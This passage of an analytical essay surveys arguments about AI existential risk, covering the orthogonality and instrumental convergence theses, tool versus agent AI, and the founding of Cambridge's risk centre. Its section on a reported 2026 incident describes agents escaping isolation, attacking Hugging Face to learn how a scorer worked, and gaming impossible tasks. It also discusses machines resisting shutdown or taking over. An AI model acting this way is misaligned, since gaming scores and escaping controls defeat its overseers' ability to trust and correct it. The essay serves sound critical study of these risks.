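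Bostrom uses an example from Parfit to distinguish intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a machine that failed to appreciate some objective moral truth might be less than fully rational and still be better than anyone at achieving its goals.

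### Means that suit almost any end

If a superintelligence could want anything, its behaviour might seem impossible to predict. Bostrom's answer is the instrumental convergence thesis, which develops an idea that Stephen Omohundro had published in 2008. It holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five and gives exceptions to each:

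| Shared means | Why it helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Copies can carry on the work |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will work for the present goal only if it still has it | Changing a goal may win other agents' trust |
| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | Thinking has costs, and expert advice may be available |
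| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Development may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Rivals may already hold them |

The exceptions show that the thesis does not describe an urge that every intelligent being must have. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, since it has little further need to think.

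A machine with a modest goal might still use more and more resources. If its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them, then use more resources to check the count, and then check it again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if using extra resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for its time.

Bostrom combines the two theses in his conclusion. Because of orthogonality, we cannot assume that a superintelligence would share the values we associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or humility. Instrumental convergence means that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might not leave us alone. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would have a use for the matter and energy that people depend on, and people might try to switch it off. It could therefore have reason to get rid of us even without any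 hostility.

A machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation produced more digits. Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity. Its good conduct while weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful.

### From "could" to "would probably"

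Bostrom's conclusions are about what we cannot safely assume, and he does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. He says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Anyone who thinks harm is probable needs at least three further claims: that the machine's goals will probably differ from ours in ways that matter, that it will pursue them in a way that makes harming us worthwhile, and that it will be able to harm us before anyone can stop it.

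An online essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the possibility of hostile AI and then reasoning as if they had shown it to be likely. It suggests they may have exaggerated both how likely hostile AI is and how much priority work on it deserves. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the orthogonality thesis alone. Even if nearly all possible goals would lead a superintelligence to do harm, developers do not choose goals at random. Bostrom says that a simple goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are, but developers are unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a machine merely because its goal is easy to program.

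Muehlhauser and Helm give a better reason. If they are right, even developers who try hard to give a machine human values will probably fail, and Bostrom's thesis explains why the machine's intelligence would not correct the mistake. The probability of harm then depends largely on how hard it is to specify or teach human values, which neither publication could measure in 2012. In a much later reply to critics of their own work on AI and human survival, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite experience as well as theory, calling the track record of existing techniques for aligning AI with human values uninspiring.

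The second claim depends on the kind of goal as well as on its content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine can cooperate with people and keep one computer, or try to seize a million computers with a 1% chance of success. If it fails, people will destroy it. The attempt yields 10,000 computers on average, compared with one from cooperating, so a machine that wants as much computing as possible takes the risk. But a machine that only wants to finish one calculation, and has a 99% chance of finishing it by cooperating, would try to seize the computers only if it had a better than 99% chance of success. Machines with limited goals are therefore much safer while people can still defeat them. That protection disappears once a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, so the list of machine advantages in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter matters here.

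The convergence thesis also depends on how a machine chooses its plans. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that facts about the world determine which plans would work, but not which plan a machine selects. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that would succeed and keep looking until it found a safe one. A defender of Bostrom can answer that a machine that reliably rejects dangerous plans already has some of the values its designers intended. This seems right, but then the thesis alone cannot show that most of the machines people actually build would be dangerous.

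Attempts to make the thesis mathematically precise have had mixed results. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad) argues that the formal results do not establish the kind of convergence that an argument for existential risk needs.

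### Two meanings of intelligence

Vincent Müller, who had surveyed AI researchers with Bostrom, later raised a more basic objection with Michael Cannon. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on a suitable reading of "intelligence", but that the two readings differ. The first premise is about general intelligence, the full range of human abilities taken further, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

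They also argue that neither meaning works for both premises. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that surpassed us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. But if the machine can only look for means to a given end, it is unclear how it would endanger anyone. For example, a chess program that considers only the board does not threaten humanity.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the standard account, it can realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no good reason why its insight should be limited in this way.

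Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider every thought on the list without accepting it. A more intelligent machine is less likely, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins", it is false that keeping a promise is always better. If "better" refers to some human moral code, the program can agree that murder violates the code and still not care.

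This reply seems to answer the charge that the argument is invalid, since a historian can understand a medieval code of honour thoroughly without feeling bound by it. But Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes change their fundamental goals after reflection, so it is still unclear why a machine would not.

Häggström explains that a machine must judge any new goal by its present one, because it has no other standard. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep the one it has. It would change its goal if, for example, a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did so, and offered it an enormous number of paperclips for agreeing.

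*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges this reasoning on the grounds that means-end rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be correct as a point about rationality, but a machine that chose its actions by how many paperclips they would lead to would still avoid rewriting its goal. The objection is more serious for machines that do not make decisions in this way.

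Häggström concedes that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He also says the argument would fail if moral truths existed, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they did, a perfectly moral machine might not spare us, as with the Kantian view that Chalmers discussed.

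Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they could be wrong and consider the danger worth investigating. They also accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage, though they do not think this would involve a superintelligence.

### The conduct of AI agents in 2026

In 2012 nobody could test these ideas on capable AI agents. In July 2026, during a test of computer-security skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

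Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, adds that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, while others wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials. The agents therefore sought information and resources as means to a goal, much as Bostrom's thesis would suggest. They also pursued the score at the expense of the test's purpose, as a literal-minded genie might.

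According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the problem. This fits Häggström's distinction between understanding a standard and caring about it.

The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to get information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who called this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. Bostrom had written that survival might matter little to software agents that can copy themselves, as long as their goals survive. The sacrifices support his view if the agents' goal was the group's success, but count against it if each agent's goal was only its own passing score. Nobody knows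 what final goals the agents had, or whether they had stable ones, and almost any behaviour fits the theory if one chooses the goal afterwards.

The incident gives little support to the claim that AI systems generally seek power over people. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they worked hard to fool the scorer. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators analysed only those that used the unauthorised message board, so their findings may not be typical of the rest. An agent's recorded reasoning may also differ from what caused its behaviour. The investigators had to rely on AI models for much of the analysis, including one that had taken part in the incident. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

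Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She did not present this personal impression as a finding of the investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading developers faked results, escaped from test environments or went against their users' wishes. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which might reveal where the agents' aims came from.

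## Who argued in these years that AI should come before other hazards?

The 2012 arguments about machines' goals are reasons to fear a superintelligence, but not to fear it more than a pandemic or a nuclear war. Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute since November 2011, made that comparison in July 2012 in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), which has a section headed "AI risk: the most important existential risk". He was answering *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, criticised the institute.

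Two years earlier, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) had made the Institute's case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* without claiming that AI was a likelier or worse danger than any other. They argue that people need scarce resources to survive and that machines may have other uses for those resources. For an overview of possible causes of human extinction, they refer readers to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs. They mention nuclear risks only as something that a machine smarter than us could help to avert. The priorities they recommend, such as research on machines that can modify themselves without changing their goals, are within work on AI. They also invite readers to send in cost-benefit analyses of ways to reduce the risk, which anyone would need in order to claim that the next dollar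 is best spent on AI.

### Muehlhauser's two reasons

Muehlhauser gave two main reasons for his ranking. The first was that "mitigating AI risk could mitigate all other existential risks, but not vice-versa." He argued that dealing with the dangers of synthetic biology and nanotechnology would gain people a few years or decades before some other technology threatened them. A Friendly AI, the Institute's term for a machine with reliably benevolent goals, could prevent all other existential catastrophes for billions of years.

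The second was that "AI is probably the first existential risk we must face". As part of the case for urgency, Muehlhauser added that an AI catastrophe is more likely than others to be existential, rather than leaving "merely billions dead".

He did not claim that AI was the most likely existential catastrophe, and he gave no probability for any hazard. His point about complete catastrophes concerns the size of the loss, so it supports putting AI first by expected loss. His first reason concerns the benefits of effort, but it covers only the value of success, not how much a donation would improve the chance of it. That AI would come first in time may be a reason to spend the next dollar on it, but this is not one of the three ways to be the top risk.

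In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky preferred to debate a narrower claim, that the Institute was "providing the most efficient x-risk reduction" ("x-risk" means existential risk). This claim is about the return on further effort, but it compares organisations rather than hazards. Whether the Institute was the best place to give is a separate question from whether AI was the largest danger.

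### AI as a cure for the other dangers

The lasting safety Muehlhauser hoped for depends on a machine keeping its goals while it rewrites itself. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict that it does. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare such a machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

If that works, the benefit could be enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazards other than AI have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any decade. Humanity's chance of getting through a thousand years is then about 37%. A superintelligence that ended these hazards today would raise the chance to 100%, a gain of 63 percentage points, while a programme that removed them completely for ten years would raise it by less than 0.4 points. But the programme would still be the better investment if a donation did more than about 170 times as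 much for its chance of success as for the superintelligence's. (This ignores any harm from an attempt at Friendly AI that goes wrong.)

One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that Friendly AI's potential to remove the other risks does little to justify the ranking unless its chance of doing so is high enough to make it better than other ways of reducing those risks. Karnofsky made a similar point in the same discussion, that Muehlhauser had discussed how beneficial it would be to address AI well, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help. This seems right, and Muehlhauser gave no estimate that would answer it. He stressed that the task was hard, because the machine's values might change for the worse as its understanding of the world changed, the most careful researchers might not be clever enough, and the whole idea of Friendly AI might be incoherent. These difficulties are good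 reasons to worry about AI, but they also make it less likely that Friendly AI will remove the other risks.

Another reader complained that Muehlhauser treated managing AI risk and building a Friendly AI as the same thing. If governments banned dangerous AI research, they would prevent an AI catastrophe, but people would have no superintelligence to protect them from pandemics. Muehlhauser replied that AI research would be much harder to ban than nuclear weapons. Bomb-makers need rare fissile material and heavy equipment that inspectors can track, while AI researchers need "a few computers". It is also hard to tell whether a program is dangerous, and the military and financial incentives to build one are huge. His point about computers is weaker now that developers train the leading systems in enormous data centres, but the other two remain serious. They are reasons to think a ban might fail,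 though they don't show that Friendly AI would succeed.

Someone else suggested delaying AI for as long as necessary, even ten thousand years, if the innovations made in the meantime would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%. Whether this is sensible depends on the other hazards. If they have a 1% chance per decade of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving a ten-thousand-year wait is about 0.004%. Muehlhauser's first reason is therefore strongest if the other hazards are large and people cannot reduce them in any other way, which would make it an odd basis for neglecting them before a Friendly AI exists.

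### Whether people could recover

Muehlhauser argued that enough people to preserve the species could survive a nuclear war, an engineered virus, a supervolcano eruption and many asteroid impacts. Some could shelter in bunkers with food, water and medicine. But a hostile superintelligence could look for the survivors and cut off their air or water.

The Oxford survey of 2008 gives this some support, because AI was the only hazard whose median estimate was as high for extinction as for a billion deaths. If we take the survey's figures literally, an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would have to be five times as likely as an equally deadly AI disaster to pose the same risk of extinction.

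These were only guesses. The argument needs evidence about how many people would survive each disaster and whether they could rebuild. Muehlhauser writes only about the survival of the species, but a nuclear war would also be existential in Bostrom's sense if it left a few thousand people who never recovered more than a subsistence economy.

Karnofsky did not think people should set priorities by whether a global catastrophe was existential. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records his view that the right thing to be interested in was global catastrophic risks, not existential ones. Someone who agrees has less reason to put AI ahead of disasters that would probably kill billions of people but leave survivors.

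Muehlhauser's second reason also depends on humanity being able to recover from a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons already existed in 2012 and superintelligence did not, so AI could be the first existential risk we must face only if a nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe. He would also have to show that dangerous AI would arrive before dangerous synthetic biology or nanotechnology. He said he could share "only the tiniest fraction" of his evidence in a blog post and referred readers to his chapter with Salamon for when AI was likely to arrive.

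### Few people at work

Muehlhauser also wrote, "People aren't doing much about these issues now." He named the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as the two organisations working most directly to reduce AI risk. According to Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080. Muehlhauser thought that a team working on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year. He explained that until very recently the Singularity Institute had mostly tried to attract supporters, through its annual Singularity Summit, the online forum Less Wrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

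In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky says he needs to describe several open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps starting with a draft on Facebook. Three people, including Muehlhauser, were handling administration and organising workshops.

The claim that AI was neglected was true, but neglect alone does not make a problem the best use of money. The first few researchers on a subject may find easy and important results, or they may have no idea where to start. One reader found it unsettling that the Institute was still at an early stage after more than a decade. Ranking AI first by the return on further effort would require comparing what an extra researcher could achieve on AI with what the same person could achieve on another hazard, such as engineered disease. Muehlhauser did not make that comparison, and other hazards may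 also have been neglected.

### Karnofsky's objections

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that there were "enormous risks and upsides associated with artificial intelligence" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors to do good. He gave his reasons on Less Wrong in May 2012, in a critique that Muehlhauser had read in draft.

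Karnofsky's first objection was that a machine designed to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its goals were safe, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Institute switched the machine on. The programmers might have expressed their values incorrectly, or expressed them perfectly but failed to foresee where they would lead. The machine might also have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until it had made large changes.

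Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%, but he quoted a comparison with cryptography by the commentator Wei Dai. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and somebody later finds that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without repeated trials, and that there might be no second attempt with a superintelligence. The objection has some force against the Institute in particular, because its own researchers argued that a small mistake in a machine's goals could be catastrophic.

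His second objection was that the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI. He called it a tool, as opposed to an agent, and his example was Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. The difference comes in the last step:

1. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have.
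2. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out.

Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected they could build even a very advanced AI as a tool. Such a tool would have no aim of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone. People could also use it to study Friendliness and to test goals safely before giving them to an agent.

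Karnofsky considered the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over competitors. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would probably not slow down to use the Institute's safety theory. He thought security measures to stop such people would be a better remedy.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's plan depended on many assumptions that all had to be true. To take an invented example, if a plan needs five assumptions, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about a third. Karnofsky particularly doubted that AI would jump suddenly from specialised programs to general superintelligence. He thought specialised tools might first change the world so much that earlier safety research became useless, and he compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before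 the Internet was in use. He also suggested that the distinction between intelligent and Friendly might make little sense in practice, since programmers already judged systems such as Siri by how helpful they were to people. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky had raised a similar doubt the year before with Jaan Tallinn, who supported the Institute. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn wanted more research of this kind, but he granted that the value of such tools was hard to assess because nobody knew how soon anyone would need them.

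Karnofsky also wrote that it was unclear whether other risks to humanity were closer than advanced AI, whether such an AI would be as powerful as the Institute thought, and whether it would attack people or negotiate with them. But he said he would have found the Institute's case strong if these had been the only objections, so his main objections were not about how AI ranked against other hazards.

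Karnofsky concluded that the Institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would increase the risk. He was also unimpressed by the organisation, which had few endorsements from people with relevant expertise and in 2009 had lost $118,803, more than a fifth of its budget, to theft. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation because so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and noted that the Institute's most prominent members did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund for later use.

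### The Institute's replies

In June, Yudkowsky (2012) answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that a tool would need the same safety specialists as an agent. He reasoned that both must predict the world and identify the user within it, and that a mistake in either task could be dangerous. He compared Karnofsky's view to claiming that a statistician who helps one company sell oranges could not help another sell bananas.

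Yudkowsky also thought that a superintelligent tool sounded safe only because people described it in ordinary English. Google Maps does not compare every possible route, and a program looking for a way to cure cancer could not compare every possible plan, so it would have to invent clever ways of searching. Mathematicians and computer scientists needed decades to develop a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A machine that did better than they did would have to do original research and write its own programs.

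The user might also be unable to check the machine's advice, for example if it recommended a DNA sequence and said that the resulting protein would cure cancer. The designers could require plans that people understand, but then they would have to define understanding. Yudkowsky borrowed a commentator's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the patient correctly understood what would happen.

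These examples show that making a machine only give advice would not solve the whole problem. Such a machine could still be less dangerous than one that acts for itself, because a person who receives bad advice can sometimes reject it. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled which design was better. He thought that specialists in Friendly AI should decide.

He also denied that the Institute had overlooked an obvious solution. AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed tools as the answer, and the leading textbook discussed Friendly AI without mentioning tools. Most software also does more than make suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for a person to approve each one.

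Muehlhauser replied to the other objections in July. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but said the Institute had claimed only that it could reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer if somebody will build an agent regardless, since a 90% chance of disaster is better than 99%. It is weaker if Karnofsky was right that reckless developers would ignore the theory, because the research would then help only if a careful team built an agent first. Muehlhauser repeated the warning from his chapter with Salamon that less careful teams might follow the careful ones.

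Muehlhauser answered the third objection by arguing that the Institute's case did not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. He said that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people liked. People could improve the odds through research, and he thought they should start now because it might take a long time. He added that even without an explosion, people might copy the first AI onto existing computers, and the world could soon have ten billion copies.

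This case has fewer specific assumptions, so it is more likely to be true, but it is less useful for ranking AI first. Machines might not do what we like and still pose only a small or slow-moving danger, and the case does not compare AI with nuclear war or disease. Karnofsky also replied that a broader mission made the Institute harder to judge, so donors would need stronger evidence that its staff were exceptionally capable. Muehlhauser had already conceded many of the criticisms of the organisation and listed the improvements it had made, including a strategic plan and closer checks on its bank accounts.

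### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016, Karnofsky was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of supporting work on AI risk.

He explained the change in more detail in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject would have recognised experts. Few people who seemed to have relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's arguments, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

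After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of appearing unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to him very similar to the Institute's. Instead, the book received a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines' values with ours was a problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use an argument like his own about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

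This was the most important reason he changed his view. It removed a reason for doubt but added little direct evidence of danger, since a claim may be false even if experts have no good argument against it.

He also had a technical reason. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and Karnofsky now thought this might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. He had also been counting on being able to see how a system reached its conclusions, which deep learning, the training of large neural networks, seemed to make very hard. He saw a greater risk that tools would prove infeasible, though he did not give up on them altogether. Developers have since built many agents, including those that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

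In May 2016 Karnofsky announced, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he justified this by how important the problem was, how few people were working on it and how likely further work was to help. He described AI as a larger "bet" that year than any of Open Philanthropy's other focus areas, though not necessarily in terms of funding. This comes close to ranking AI first by the return on further effort, but only for one funder in one year. In September he added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and still had a good deal of sympathy for people whose views were closer to his old ones.

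## What did the founders of the Cambridge centre say about AI in 2012?

In 2012, while Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute were arguing about whether the Institute deserved donations, one of its donors, Jaan Tallinn, was helping to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype, had been among the Institute's ten largest donors since 2010, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, which gave him its Guardian Award for 2012. His co-founders were the philosopher Huw Price and the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. Karnofsky had complained that few people with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's arguments, whereas CSER had well-known academics behind it from the start. However, its three founders differed considerably over AI.

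### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

On 30 August 2011 Tallinn spoke at a conference in Copenhagen. A blogger who heard him reported the next day, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), that Tallinn had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, feared that it would wipe out humanity, and wished more people would think about the danger. The blogger thought AI was much further off, and did not see why human extinction should worry anyone if a more intelligent species took over and nobody suffered in the transition.

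Price was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge when he shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) recalls that he had heard of the intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone anyone with so much practical experience of software. Price already knew Rees, who had warned for years that technology might threaten human survival, and thought he could be useful as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men.

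The project became public in April 2012. In a short notice on Less Wrong, *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, Muehlhauser approved of the people involved but thought the results would depend heavily on whom they chose to run it. One reader was worried to see Bostrom's name, because if the same few people advised every such organisation, they might all overlook the same dangers. Muehlhauser considered Bostrom's involvement one of his greatest causes for hope. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), published at the end of June, lists Bostrom, Chalmers, the geneticist George Church and the statistician David Spiegelhalter among the advisers.

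Price and Tallinn published a joint article on AI in August. On 25 November the University of Cambridge announced the planned centre under the title *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. Most newspaper readers first heard of the centre then.

### The joint statement

In their short statement, the founders write that many scientists fear new, extinction-level risks from human technology. They name AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and the possible extreme effects of man-made climate change. AI comes first in the list and is the only hazard for which they recommend an introduction, the article by Price and Tallinn in the version that the Lifeboat Foundation printed. The founders leave out nuclear war, perhaps because it was not a new risk.

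The founders write that the seriousness of the risks from AI and the other hazards is "difficult to assess, but that in itself seems a cause for concern". They do not claim that AI is a more likely or worse hazard than the others, and they could not rank the risks without first assessing them.

But uncertainty is not always a good reason to study something. Anders Sandberg, who had run the Oxford survey with Bostrom, discussed this in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. If experts disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would want astronomers to find out. Hardly anyone would pay for research into the danger from people who summon demons, although nobody has measured that danger either. Sandberg expected many readers to put AI in the same category as the demons. He thought this was overconfident, partly because experts disagree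 about AI. The founders' argument therefore also depends on the claim that the dangers they list are not vanishingly improbable.

Price defines existential risks, roughly, as catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault", which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. He reports that the founders agreed that technological risks most needed more attention, because natural dangers that could also wipe us out, such as asteroids and volcanoes, were comparatively minor and already comparatively well studied. This ranking is about where further effort would do most good, and it puts technological risks first as a group, of which AI is only one.

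### Three founders, three opinions

Tallinn was the most worried about AI. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price recalls him saying that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. In an essay two months later, Price reports the weaker claim that the chance was "as high as" that of dying from those diseases, and adds that Tallinn is not always so pessimistic.

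Either version implies a high probability. If Tallinn gave himself a 20% chance of dying of each disease, then on a bad day he gave AI about 20% or more. That is far above the median estimate of 5% for extinction by AI in the 2008 Oxford survey. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey covered the period to 2100 and an accident could kill Tallinn without ending humanity. His Copenhagen talk suggests he was thinking of extinction, though. No other founder came as close to calling AI the top existential risk. But he compared it with diseases, which are not existential risks, and someone that gloomy about AI might be equally gloomy about nuclear war.

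Rees was more concerned about biology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute who later ran the Cambridge centre, wrote in a forum discussion of the launch, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), that Rees considered biological risks his "no.1 concern". He added that Rees had offered bets that a biological catastrophe would kill about a million people in the coming years.

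In a radio interview with WNYC Studios after the launch, Rees listed nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change, and added that "perhaps" computer networks would develop a mind of their own, though he said this might be science fiction. Asked which existential risk was the least probable, he answered, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know." He was expressing a hope rather than giving an estimate, but Tallinn probably would not have named AI in answer to that question.

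Rees and Tallinn may have disagreed less than this suggests, because a catastrophe that kills a million people is far short of extinction. According to the median estimates in the Oxford survey, an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill at least a million people, but AI was more than twice as likely to cause human extinction. Someone who accepted these estimates could take Rees's side of the bet and still agree with Tallinn that AI was more likely to wipe out humanity.

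Price's position was between theirs. He wrote that he had not "yet seen a strong case" for as much pessimism as Tallinn had shown in the taxi, but he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity would come through the arrival of machine intelligence in reasonable shape. He had also met many scholars who thought existential risks were important and neglected but disagreed about which was most pressing. A Cambridge zoologist, for example, was most afraid that somebody might soon release designer bacteria, by mistake or on purpose, and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. The zoologist admitted to being no expert on AI, and Price did not claim to be one either.

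### The article of August 2012

Price and Tallinn describe the danger from AI in *Artificial intelligence*, published in The Conversation. They attribute much of the argument to "the pessimists" and do not say exactly how far they agree.

Price and Tallinn describe human intelligence as a fixed bar and the ability of machines as a rising curve. The power of computer chips was doubling every two years, and programs had already overtaken people at chess and trivia games. They write that a steeply rising curve and a horizontal line "seem destined to intersect". But the two will meet only if the curve keeps rising and measures the same thing as the line. Computing power is not a measure of intelligence, and Price and Tallinn admit that nobody knew the size of the gap between machines and people, because nobody knew exactly what made human thought different. They mention some trends that pointed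 to the middle of this century, including Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of when people might be able to emulate a brain.

The rest of the pessimists' case is close to Good's and Bostrom's. Machines that write better programs than people do could set off an intelligence explosion, and they might be indifferent to us without being hostile. The pessimists' reason is that we value love, happiness and even survival because of an evolutionary history that machines would not share, and that hostility is an animal emotion too. Price and Tallinn compare our position to that of gorillas, which are dying out mostly because people have changed their environment, not because people hate them.

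The founders concluded that nobody knew enough to estimate the risk with much confidence. They saw this as a reason for caution and compared it to the way police examine a suspicious package with an expensive robot, even though very few turn out to be bombs. The comparison is a fair defence of caution, but the police know from experience roughly how often packages explode and what to do with them, and nobody had such experience with superintelligent machines.

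### Price's three propositions

Price gave a fuller argument under his own name in January 2013. It has three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are largely accidents of biology.
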